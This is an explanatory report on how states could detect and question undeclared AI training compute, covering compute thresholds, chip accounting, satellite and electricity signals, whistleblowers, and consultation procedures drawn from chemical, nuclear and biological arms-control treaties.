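# Compelled access and inspection for undeclared AI training compute

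## Undeclared training compute and why routine monitoring cannot settle every suspicion

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Chip speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations a chip performs each second. Under many proposals for governing advanced AI, a developer would have to report any training run above a certain amount of compute, get approval for it, or not do it at all. A company or state could secretly break such a rule by training on computers it never reported or by running an unreported job on reported ones. Checking a suspicion that this has happened may require compelled access, which is access to premises, records, equipment or people that the inspected party is legally required to give. Several arms-control treaties contain such duties, but states so far seem to have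 no equivalent agreement for AI.

### What a compute threshold measures

The usual unit for comparing clusters is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one NVIDIA H100 chip, about 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. If 5,000 H100s train one model for 90 days at 40% of their rated speed (an ordinary assumption), the run uses about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for presumed "systemic risk" at 10²⁵ FLOP. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines AI development as large-scale when it occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. It adds that a practical threshold might be much higher, since frontier developers were already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025.

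The main reason to count operations, rather than measure something closer to the danger, is that chips are easy to find and count. In the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, independent scientists point out that frontier training needs enormous amounts of computation, which have doubled roughly every six months over the past decade, and that the machines fill large buildings. A government can also withhold chips, which it can hardly do with an algorithm, and one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. The alternatives look worse because electricity has too many other uses for anyone to account for all of it, as Baker and colleagues note, and because data and algorithms take up very little physical space.

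FLOP is not a measure of danger. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say only that the size of a pre-training run is sometimes a proxy for risk. They use it partly because the field does not yet understand AI safety well enough to apply a rule they might prefer, which would base approval on a developer's evidence that its system is safe.

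As algorithms improve, developers can reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a fixed compute limit permits more capable models each year. If efficiency doubled annually, a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would after three years permit a capability that initially required 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Baker and colleagues accept that verification probably cannot hold back a given capability indefinitely, and would use it to monitor the frontier while others prepare defences.

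Reinforcement learning makes training compute harder to count. In pre-training, a model learns to predict very large amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, developers have the model attempt problems, grade the attempts and adjust the model towards whatever scored well. Much of the computation in this later stage can go into producing the attempts. That work resembles ordinary use of a finished model, and developers can spread it over machines with fairly low-bandwidth connections between them. A limit on pre-training leaves out this whole stage, and a limit on "training" needs a further rule about whether discarded attempts count. Scher and Thiergart cover only pre-training and concede that later agreements may have to cover what comes after it.

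Using more computation for inference, when someone runs a model, can also produce better results without adding to the training total. The model can reason for longer, or many copies of it can work on one problem. Baker and colleagues write that it is also not clear that a frontier model needs large-scale deployment to be dangerous.

A FLOP threshold is better for deciding whom to look at than for deciding what is safe. If inspectors find an unreported training run above the limit, they have found a breach, but someone would still have to evaluate the model to learn whether it was dangerous.

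### Undeclared runs and undeclared clusters

Under the scheme that Baker and colleagues describe, every organisation that owns or uses large amounts of AI compute confidentially declares which clusters it has and what ran on them. A verifier then checks that the declarations are correct and complete. A declaration is incomplete if it omits a job that ran on a declared cluster (an undeclared run) or omits a cluster entirely (an undeclared cluster). An undeclared cluster could be at a secret site, but it could also be an unreported hall in a data centre that inspectors already visit.

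With an undeclared run, the verifier at least knows which cluster to examine. It can add up the chip-hours the cluster had available, subtract those the declared work explains, and see whether the remainder would be enough for a violation. To test the declared part, it can re-run samples of the work on a computer that both sides trust. Researchers call this compute accounting, and its weakness is the size of the remainder. If the accounts for a cluster of 100,000 H100s are accurate to within 5%, the unexplained 5% equals the output of 5,000 chips. Over 90 days, that is enough for the 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP run worked out above, so a reportable run could go unnoticed within the margin of error.

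Better instruments would reduce the error. *AI needs trust*, a September 2026 commentary from the Lowy Institute, cites early results suggesting that patterns of electricity use can help distinguish training from other computation. But Scher and Thiergart expect such methods to struggle against a well-resourced state trying to disguise its work, which is the main concern here.

Verifiers cannot meter an undeclared cluster. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for buildings. Verifiers would locate the chips through declarations and inspections or by monitoring the factories, then use cameras and further visits to confirm that the chips are not moved. This approach depends on stopping smuggling and on having a reliable inventory of the chips already sold. Distributed training makes it harder, because several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each can carry out one large run together.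 Each site might look too small to monitor, so they think verifiers may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. Developers can also rent machines in a country outside the agreement.

A violator will presumably take the safer of these routes. Suppose a regime would catch 90% of undeclared runs but only 20% of undeclared clusters. A violator who knows this would use an undeclared cluster and be caught only about 20% of the time, and more meters at declared sites would not raise that rate. A violator might also split the work, keeping each part under the limit. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer against this, such as setting the threshold for each kind of check at half the amount of real concern.

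For the same reason, declarations alone cannot clear a state. Inspectors can visit every declared site and become very confident that each entry is true, but they cannot establish from those visits that nothing is missing. The reporting scheme that the UN Scientific Advisory Board discusses has this gap. Developers would notify their government or an international body before a large training run, and cloud providers would check for the notification before providing the computing power. That should stop a customer who failed to notify, but it would do little about a developer that owns its chips or a provider that colludes with the customer. The Board itself says that self-reporting does not replace external oversight.

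Chip tracking reduces uncertainty about undeclared compute but doesn't eliminate it. If the factory's records show 20,000 more chips than inspectors can find, the missing chips may be in a secret cluster, but they may also be broken or in storage, or the records may be wrong. The verifier needs some way to find out which explanation is correct.

### What a backstop adds

Discrepancies would be routine. A verifier that checks 200 clusters every month, with a test that raises a false alarm 1% of the time, would face about 24 false alarms a year even if nobody cheated. Intelligence reports and tips from employees would raise further suspicions.

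Arms-control practice handles such cases in escalating steps. Officials from the two sides first consult each other. One party can then make a clarification request, a formal demand that the other explain an ambiguous fact by a deadline. If the answer does not settle the matter, inspectors visit the site. The most demanding form of visit is the challenge inspection, modelled on the treaty that bans chemical weapons, in which inspectors go to a suspected site, declared or not, at short notice and at another party's request. For AI, Baker and colleagues sketch a similar sequence, from clarification to focused investigations, then to more intrusive checks where the doubt arose, a temporary pause of the cluster and partial penalties. Each step is more burdensome than the one before, so a sensible regime would try to resolve most cases in the early steps.

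The upper rungs are held in reserve for suspicions that declarations and monitoring cannot resolve. Their most common use may be to clear states that are wrongly suspected. If a state truthfully says that a warehouse full of chips is a weather-forecasting centre, it gains more by letting inspectors in than by repeating the claim.

Compelled access can also deter cheating. An undeclared cluster is attractive while inspectors may enter only declared buildings. A right to enter other buildings makes it riskier to build one, even if states seldom use that right, as long as the would-be violator believes they might.

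One government's intelligence may also fail to convince others, who cannot easily verify it and may suspect that government's motives. A report from inspectors whom all parties have authorised is easier to act on. In the nuclear field, the International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance and refers apparent violations to states, chiefly through the UN Security Council, and those states decide the penalties. Baker and colleagues observe that a verifier could presume a violation from a refusal to cooperate, and that an agreement could define the refusal itself as a breach. Without a duty to admit inspectors, a state that refuses them has done nothing unlawful.

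Inspection carries real risks for the inspected party. The most valuable thing in a frontier data centre is the trained model, and the Lowy Institute commentary warns that a verifier with its own laboratories could use a visit to spy on a rival's methods. Many researchers would therefore prefer technology that can check for undeclared training without visits, such as chips that log their own activity for confidential analysis, but it is not ready. Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually have several independent layers of such checks, but that the hardware-based layers are likely to be open to circumvention until much more research is done. The UN Scientific Advisory Board collected estimates from experts who disagree widely about hardware that rival states could rely on. Some think it could reach production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while others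 think it is impossible. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for the missing technology, and that inspectors could start counting chips at once if governments let them in. For the next few years, then, an agreement would rely heavily on inspectors, interviewers and whistleblowers.

### The position between states in December 2026

No treaty in force appears to let one state inspect another's AI compute. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, a treaty opened for signature in 2024, relies instead on reports by its members and on their domestic oversight bodies. The other international efforts are dialogues, declarations or proposals.

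In September 2026 the United States and China established a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the term both leaders adopted for AI, and a channel for communicating about incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House did not say what would count as an incident, and that its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". An American administration that holds this view is unlikely to accept foreign inspectors in its data centres. When the leaders next met, in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

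Trump and Xi did reach one understanding there. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. Bessent described no way to check this, and the understanding does not concern training compute.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in September that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were isolated and unverifiable, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, he urged member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. The suggested starting point was agreement on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The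 Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). A day later, he called at the Security Council for common methods to "evaluate and verify risks", in the words of Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A testing regime could eventually lead to inspections, but no state has yet accepted one, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

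Researchers have more detailed plans. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, has published a draft agreement. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how the two countries might check each other's commitments and conclude that arrangements acceptable to both still need research and testing.

For now, a government that suspects a large undeclared training run abroad can raise it through diplomatic channels, where the other side has no evident duty to answer. It can also monitor the suspected activity with satellites and signals intelligence, which arms-control negotiators call national technical means, or try to restrict the suspect's access to chips. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, AsiaOne reported, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas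 data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power.

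## Evidence that can open a case

A government needs specific evidence to confront another about a suspected training run, such as a discrepancy in customs figures or a tip from an electrician. This evidence will almost always be indirect. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) concludes that an outside state can learn the broad outline of another state's investment in computing and electrical power, but has no reliable way to learn in detail what the machines compute. Most of the available signs also appear at sites where nobody has broken a rule, so how often a sign raises false alarms matters as much as how much it can detect.

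### Gaps in the chip records

Chip accounting compares the number of AI chips manufacturers have sold with the number owners can show. The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would begin by collecting the previous few years' sales records from chip makers, distributors and server builders.

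Researchers without such powers have already matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, in Epoch AI's public database *AI Chip Owners*. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) start from this database and think that much of the remainder could be matched too, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. They use that figure as a rough upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster. The bound is loose, since a million chips would make a cluster larger than any that frontier developers had in early 2025. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI's researchers had identified the buildings that house only about 15% of the chips, though they were looking only for large, visible buildings.

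Gaps often have mundane causes. Epoch AI generally counts chips when the vendor records the revenue, but the buyer may be a firm that assembles servers for someone else, and installing those servers can take weeks or months more. Bookkeeping errors can also create gaps. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the organisation discovered in April 2026 that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's chips from its category of "other" owners, which had inflated the category by about 1 million H100-equivalents. That error, in a careful public database, was roughly as large as the whole quantity that Koopmanschap and Barten leave unexplained.

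Chip smuggling into China gives some idea of what records look like when people are evading a rule. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total smuggled through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The interval is wide largely because nobody knows what share of smuggling has been detected. The paper assumes a share between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It also discounts the allegations, assuming that only about 80% of the reporting is accurate. Even with an exact total, a verifier would not know whether the chips sit in a few large clusters or in thousands of small offices.

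Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but when Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. Most of the missing 50,000 appear to be newer and faster than the H100, so Epoch AI counts them as about 111,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a very large cluster. They could instead be in a warehouse, and the model includes the possibility that none of them reached China. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, reports that some of the company's ultimate owners may have Chinese ties. This evidence is a good reason to ask Megaspeed for an explanation, but it doesn't establish that anyone has built a secret data centre.

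Customs data can extend the search to whole countries. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists a September 2026 finding that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling would explain the difference, but part of it might come from how customs services record goods that pass through a third port.

Procurement notices give much smaller numbers. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months, and says its totals are almost certainly too low. Fifty-six chips are too few to train a frontier model, but the notices identify buyers and middlemen. Online advertisements are weaker evidence. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings in China that implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but warned that the data were patchy and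 likely unreliable.

### Electricity, heat and satellite images

A data centre turns nearly all of its electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is the easiest part to recognise from above. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts (MW) and fit into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. Cooling them usually takes large chillers and a row of cooling towers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a small building with a row of them stands out.

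This advantage disappears quickly as clusters get smaller. The table follows Koopmanschap and Barten on what is visible, and adds how long each cluster would take to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the European Union's threshold, at 40% of its rated speed.

| H100-equivalents | Power draw | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | What an outside observer could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 100 MW | 3 days | Very large cooling and power equipment, difficult to conceal |
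| 10,000 | about 10 MW | 29 days | Cooling towers on an unusually small building |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | 10 months | Chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | 8 years | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

The 1,000-chip row is the difficult case because a cluster of that size could pass the European threshold within a year while looking like a hotel from above.

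The evidence for a detection limit near 10 MW is thin. It comes mainly from a program that the researcher Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it, the largest of which drew 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. Such a program's usefulness for scanning a whole country would also depend on how many ordinary buildings it flagged by mistake.

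Human analysts can examine a suspected site more closely. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, they look for cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations, and use building permits to find the address. But they need a lead first. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that data centres below 100 MW may entirely escape news coverage and existing databases, and could together hold a significant amount of compute.

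Electricity records offer a separate check if the utilities cooperate. Data centres draw a high, steady load day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. But telephone exchanges, refrigerated warehouses, some factories and cryptocurrency mines also have steady loads. The US government has identified 137 such mines, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, few enough for analysts to work through. Above 0.1 MW the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000, not counting the millions of ordinary businesses with similar loads. MIRI's draft agreement notes that governments can share electricity data more readily than most intelligence.

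These limits apply when nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that if an owner disguises a building's purpose or reduces the signs detectable from outside, nobody can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. However, Baker and colleagues point out that an unusual site, such as one underground, would probably need more money and more accomplices, any of whom might talk.

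None of this helps much with an undeclared run on a declared cluster, because the building looks the same whatever the chips are doing. The first sign would more likely be a discrepancy in the site's compute accounts, which can also have an innocent explanation. Scher and Thiergart explain that chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so an operator might declare a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵.

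### Network traffic and scattered clusters

When a company trains a model in one building, nearly all the data the chips exchange stays inside, so outside networks carry little trace of the work. But when training is spread across several sites, they must keep sending each other updates to the model. A steady, heavy exchange between two unexplained buildings could therefore raise suspicion, though it could also be a backup service or a video company copying its library. Koopmanschap and Barten give no minimum cluster size for signals intelligence because it relies on signs that an operator can suppress.

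The traffic between training sites is also shrinking. Clark (2025), in a newsletter on AI research, describes a method from Google's DeepMind laboratory that trains models across separate sites to similar quality with about a hundredth of the bandwidth. Updates that once needed a link of 100 gigabits per second would need about 1 gigabit per second.

MIRI's draft agreement would make owners register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Chips in different places count as one cluster if they have fast links or work together, so the draft already forbade scattered training. But MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that an evader could have gathered thousands of chips in groups too small to register. If inspectors found one group, its owner could deny that it belonged to anything larger. The paper proposes also requiring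 registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. In MIRI's simulations, this nearly doubled the cost of secret frontier-scale training and forced the evader to use five times as many sites.

MIRI considers it highly unlikely that such a network could stay secret, because it would need tens of thousands of sites and technicians to visit each one. That judgment also depends on governments having already located nearly all existing chips. If a million were still untraced, an evader could in principle set up more than 60,000 groups of 16. Satellites would not help find any of them, so a verifier would have to rely on purchase records and on the people doing the work.

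### Suppliers, staff and intelligence services

A hidden data centre needs transformers, chillers and generators as well as chips, and somebody has to sell and install them. Supplier records can therefore reveal a large order for a site that officially does not exist, but such an order might also come from a hospital, or from an ordinary cloud company using a shell company to hide its plans from competitors. Changes in employment are harder to interpret. Several proposals would have verifiers track where AI researchers work, on the theory that a secret project has to recruit them, but researchers also move to start-ups or leave the field. Koopmanschap and Barten rate employment and sales records together with human intelligence, building permits and company documents. They judge that, if nobody is hiding the facility, this group of evidence works for clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or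 more, and only partly for smaller ones.

Whistleblowers can provide much more direct evidence. According to Baker and colleagues, the people who would know about an undeclared cluster include the engineers who use it, construction crews, guards, suppliers and the staff who approve the invoices. The published credits for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, list 287 contributors, and those for Google's Gemini list 1,254. If 300 people know about a violation and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 95%. With 30 people, it falls to 26%. A government could lower it further by choosing only loyal staff and telling each of them little, and Baker and colleagues expect AI to reduce the number of people needed.

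One proposed whistleblower programme is designed to work even though a state may monitor its employees' computers and telephones. Relevant staff would regularly visit a building that the verifier controls, and every visit would last equally long so that nobody outside could tell who had reported something. The verifier could also show each employee the parts of the employer's declaration that concern their own work and ask whether those parts are true. An employee might then expose a false declaration without having known that there was a violation.

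An honest whistleblower can still be wrong. If declarations are confidential, a contractor may report a secretive site without knowing that it was declared to the verifier years ago. A whistleblower may also report a large classified computer that turns out to run weapons simulations, which a rule about AI training would not forbid.

Intelligence services could in principle find a cluster of any size by recruiting an insider or intercepting messages. Unlike a formal whistleblower programme, these methods do not require the suspect's cooperation. How well they work is largely secret, but the nuclear precedent is encouraging. According to Baker and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. Scher and Thiergart suggest that agencies could also look for AI in military or commercial use that is far more capable than any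 declared model. A better algorithm could also explain such a gap, and a state that used its secret model only for AI research or hacking might never reveal it this way.

### Why most flagged sites would be innocent

Suppose a verifier watches 500 sites, one of which belongs to a violator, and flags any site that shows a sign found at 90% of violators' sites and 1% of all others. On average, it will flag 0.9 violating sites (1 × 0.9) and 4.99 innocent ones (499 × 0.01). The chance that a flagged site belongs to the violator is therefore about 15% (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 4.99)).

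Even with a good sign like this one, five of the six flagged sites are innocent, because there are so many more innocent sites than guilty ones. If the false-alarm rate were 5%, which may be closer to the truth for some of the signs above, the verifier would flag about 26 sites, and each would have only a 3.5% chance of being guilty.

A second sign with the same error rates would raise the 15% to about 94% if its errors were unrelated to those of the first, but often they are related. For example, a cryptocurrency mine has a steady electricity load and a lot of cooling equipment for the same reason, so a verifier that checks both learns less than it would from two independent signs. Errors in a satellite image and an employee's report are more likely to be unrelated.

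Inspecting all six sites would put five innocent owners through an expensive visit that might expose their secrets. The verifier could write to all six first, which would be cheaper. Many innocent owners can explain themselves easily. A cryptocurrency mine, for example, can prove from its output that it has been mining, and anyone can check the proof quickly. Suppose that the letters clear four in five of the innocent sites and that the violator cannot answer satisfactorily. About two sites would then remain, each with a 47% chance of being guilty.

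The violator might lie convincingly. If a false explanation succeeded half the time, the verifier's overall chance of catching the violator would drop from 90% to 45%. A satisfactory answer should therefore lower a site's priority but not permanently close the file, and the verifier should check some answers against independent records. A letter also warns the violator, which is a reason to set a short deadline and to let the verifier skip the letter when evidence might disappear. For most flagged sites, a question is still a much better use of resources than a visit.

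### What a request should contain

Researchers have written more about sensors than about how much evidence a state should need before it can demand an answer, and Koopmanschap and Barten explicitly leave open what should trigger a response. Measurements alone cannot settle how much evidence is enough. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating on-site inspections under a proposed ban on nuclear tests, because seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept. The negotiators failed to agree, and the treaty that states signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

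It makes sense to require less evidence for a question than for an inspection. A 15% probability of a serious violation is ample reason to send a letter, but many governments would not open a frontier laboratory to foreign inspectors on that basis. But inspection can't require proof, since a state with proof would hardly need to inspect.

A useful request would identify the site or shipment, the relevant dates and the rule the requester thinks was broken. It would also estimate the size of the suspected cluster, because a site with 200 chips is not worth a dispute if the rule applies only from 10,000. The requester should say which innocent explanations it has considered and what information would settle the question. In a case like Megaspeed's, it could compare import records with the site inventories and ask where the other 50,000 chips are. Invoices, serial numbers and photographs might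 be enough to account for them. If the requester only asserts that a country is training secret models, an honest government has no specific claim to answer.

Governments will hesitate to supply such detail when it comes from a spy or an intercepted message. They can often disclose what they know without revealing how they know it, for instance by naming a building and citing a commercial satellite image of it. This fails when the fact itself would reveal the source, as when only three people knew a delivery date. Daley's proposal for testing verification methods could serve as a model for such cases. A panel that both sides trust, or whose members have security clearance, would examine the sensitive material and release only its conclusions and their range of uncertainty. Daley admits that this achieves little if the parties distrust the panel, and rival states may struggle to agree on its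 members.

Evidence might also be fabricated. A government might invent a tip to get inspectors into a rival's data centre, and an individual might invent one for a reward. Baker and colleagues propose paying whistleblowers only when independent evidence confirms their allegation. The verifier can also check whether the person could plausibly have known what they report, and ask for a detail it can test, such as the make of the generators.

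An accurate tip may still describe legal conduct. In June 2025 Malaysia's government was checking press reports that Chinese engineers had flown in with hard drives full of data to build AI models on Nvidia chips in local data centres, according to Fortune (2025). But renting chips abroad was not in itself forbidden, and in April 2026 Epoch AI still described American export rules as generally allowing Chinese customers to use cloud computing outside China, with some restrictions. A verifier should therefore ask early whether the alleged conduct would break a rule.

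Tips too weak to act on alone may still be worth keeping. Suppose a certain kind of tip is five times as likely to arrive about a guilty site as about an innocent one. In the example of 500 sites, one such tip raises the probability of guilt from 0.2% to about 1%, which is probably too low to justify even a letter. Three unrelated tips about the same building would raise it to 20%. The verifier would have to confirm that the tips were unrelated, because three tips from people who had all read the same newspaper story would count as one.

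## Consultation and clarification between states

Some arms-control treaties legally require governments to answer questions about suspicious sites, because asking achieves little if a government can ignore the request. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the production, possession and use of chemical weapons, has the most detailed procedure. The convention took effect in 1997 and had 193 member states by 2021. Its members run the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which has a conference of all members, a smaller Executive Council, and a staff of officials and inspectors under a Director-General.

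### The steps in Article IX

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, first requires states to consult about any problem, directly or through the OPCW or the United Nations. The next six paragraphs set out what a state can do if it doubts another state's compliance.

| Step | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request (paragraph 2) | One state asks another to explain a doubtful matter | Answer within 10 days |
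| Request through the Council (paragraph 4) | The Council passes on the question, then the answer | 24 hours to forward the question, 10 days to answer, 24 hours to pass the answer back |
| Further clarification (paragraph 4) | The Council asks again, and the Director-General may set up a group of experts | None |
| Special session of the Council (paragraph 4) | The Council may recommend any measure it thinks appropriate | None |
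| Special session of the conference (paragraph 7) | All members may consider the case and recommend measures | Available if the doubt remains 60 days after the request to the Council, or sooner if it is urgent |

The asking state should therefore have a first answer through the Council within about 12 days. After that, the pace depends on the governments involved, because the second answer and the experts' report have no deadlines. The 60-day period starts with the request to the Council, so a state that first spends 10 days on a direct exchange may wait about 70 days before it can call for the conference on the ground of delay.

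Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state questioned about its compliance must provide enough information to settle the doubt and explain how it does so. Merely stating that it obeys the treaty would not be enough. If a similar rule applied to AI, a government asked about 5,000 missing chips would have to say where they are and show that the chips it identifies are the missing ones. A private company may hold some of the facts. American rules under the chemical convention give firms five working days to supply such information.

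The experts may come from the OPCW's staff or, if nobody there is suitable, from elsewhere. They examine the available information and write a factual report. These seven paragraphs give nobody, including the experts, the right to enter a building, although two states may agree on a visit between themselves. A state under suspicion can also ask the Council to help clear up the matter (paragraph 5), which could help a government that wants to end rumours about one of its sites. The Council has to inform all the members of any request it receives, so the question is then no longer private.

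A state may skip all of these steps. Under paragraph 2, states should try clarification first "whenever possible", but paragraphs 2 and 7 both expressly preserve their right to request a challenge inspection. A state can therefore request one as soon as it becomes suspicious, or while it is still waiting for an answer.

### Questions from the nuclear inspectorate

In the nuclear field, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) itself questions states. Under a safeguards agreement, a state reports its nuclear material to the Agency and lets inspectors check the reports. Article 69 of Iran's agreement obliges it to amplify or clarify those reports when the Agency asks. Article 4.d of the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors wider access, covers any question or inconsistency. It requires the Agency to let the state explain before requesting access, unless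 the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. The Agency may not draw a conclusion until the state has had that opportunity. Neither article specifies how many days the state has to answer.

The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2024) describes one such request. In 2019 the Agency invoked both articles to ask about possible undeclared nuclear material and activities at four locations in Iran, and gave Iran detailed information to support its questions. The Agency was still reporting on the matter in May 2024.

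Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the accusing state alone decides whether to skip clarification. Under the Additional Protocol, the International Atomic Energy Agency normally has to ask for clarification first and needs a reason not to. The nuclear arrangement may suit an AI verifier that keeps its own register of chips, since most of its questions would come from comparing that register with inspectors' counts. It suits intelligence tips less well, because the government that supplied the tip would have to trust the verifier with it.

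### The US–Soviet and US–Russian commissions

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, had no international agency to check their nuclear treaties. They relied mainly on satellites and, in later treaties, on data exchanges and visits. Each treaty had a commission where officials from both sides discussed problems, starting with the Standing Consultative Commission in the 1970s. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) explains that each government decided for itself whether the other was complying. Most questions were technical, and an explanation or a small change of procedure settled them.

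A dispute over a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, was much harder to settle. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed large early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, and this one was inland. The United States raised the issue in the commission in 1983. Soviet officials said that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted, and complained in turn about American radars in Greenland and Britain. In 1987 three members of the US Congress visited the site and doubted that the radar would be much use for tracking objects in space. Soviet representatives eventually conceded the point in the commission.

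Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the radar in September 1989, six years after the Americans first asked about it. Podvig and Woolf think that the evidence and politics both helped. American officials had reportedly warned that they would struggle to get the next nuclear treaty, START, through the Senate while the dispute continued, and Gorbachev wanted that treaty.

The United States and Russia settled a START case more quietly in 2007, when Russia tested the RS-24, essentially an existing single-warhead missile with several warheads on it. The treaty prohibited adding warheads to an existing type and required a new type to be substantially different from the old ones. The United States decided not to contest the missile, and the commission agreed that Russia would attach a red-painted box to the new missile's container so that inspectors could tell it from the old one. Consultation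 succeeded here if the aim was to keep the treaty working, but a count of quietly settled cases would include some, like this one, in which a state had arguably broken the rules.

Consultation failed over the 9M729, a cruise missile that the United States believed could fly further than the 1987 INF Treaty allowed. American diplomats raised the matter in 2013, but the treaty's commission did not formally meet about it until late 2016, and Washington did not name the missile until late 2017. Podvig and Woolf are virtually certain that Russia knew which missile the Americans meant. Still, because the accusation was vague, Moscow could reply that it had seen no evidence, and the two governments never agreed on the basic facts. The United States withdrew, and the treaty ended in August 2019.

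### Cuba's complaint of 1997

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and its Article V requires only that members consult and cooperate to solve problems. Members later added a procedure for formal meetings, which Jean Pascal Zanders describes in *Treaties are like roses* (The Trench, 2022). Any member can request a meeting, and the treaty's three depositary governments (Britain, Russia and the United States) must convene it within 60 days.

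Cuba was the first to use this right. On 21 October 1996 an American anti-narcotics plane crossed the island on an authorised flight. In December Cuban officials found an infestation of *Thrips palmi*, an insect that damages crops, and Cuba accused the United States of releasing it from the plane. The Americans replied that the pilot had seen a Cuban commercial aircraft below and had used a smoke generator to mark his position.

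Cuba rejected this explanation and, on 30 June 1997, asked for the formal meeting, which opened in Geneva 56 days later, chaired by the British ambassador Ian Soutar. According to *The Past, Present and Future of BWC Article V Consultations* (2022), from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), each side had 30 minutes to make its case. Cuba asked for an investigation, and the United States objected that it had already supplied the facts. The request went no further at the meeting.

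The BWC States Parties' *Report of the Formal Consultative Meeting of States Parties* (1997) shows that some of the other governments thought holding the meeting had fulfilled the duty to consult, while others thought there had been too little time to resolve everything. They agreed to let states submit comments, including from their own technical experts, for another month, and about a dozen did. In December Soutar wrote to all members that it had "not proved possible to reach a definitive conclusion", partly because the subject was technically complex and so much time had passed.

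It was clear that the plane had flown over Cuba and that the island had an infestation, but the two governments disagreed about whether the flight had caused it. Neither did much to find out. Zanders notes that Cuba apparently never challenged the United States to show that the plane's equipment could not spread insects or their eggs. The United States did not ask for an independent genetic analysis of the insects to help establish where they came from. The process did not establish whether the accusation was true, but Zanders thinks it managed the conflict well because both governments stated their positions and then let the matter rest.

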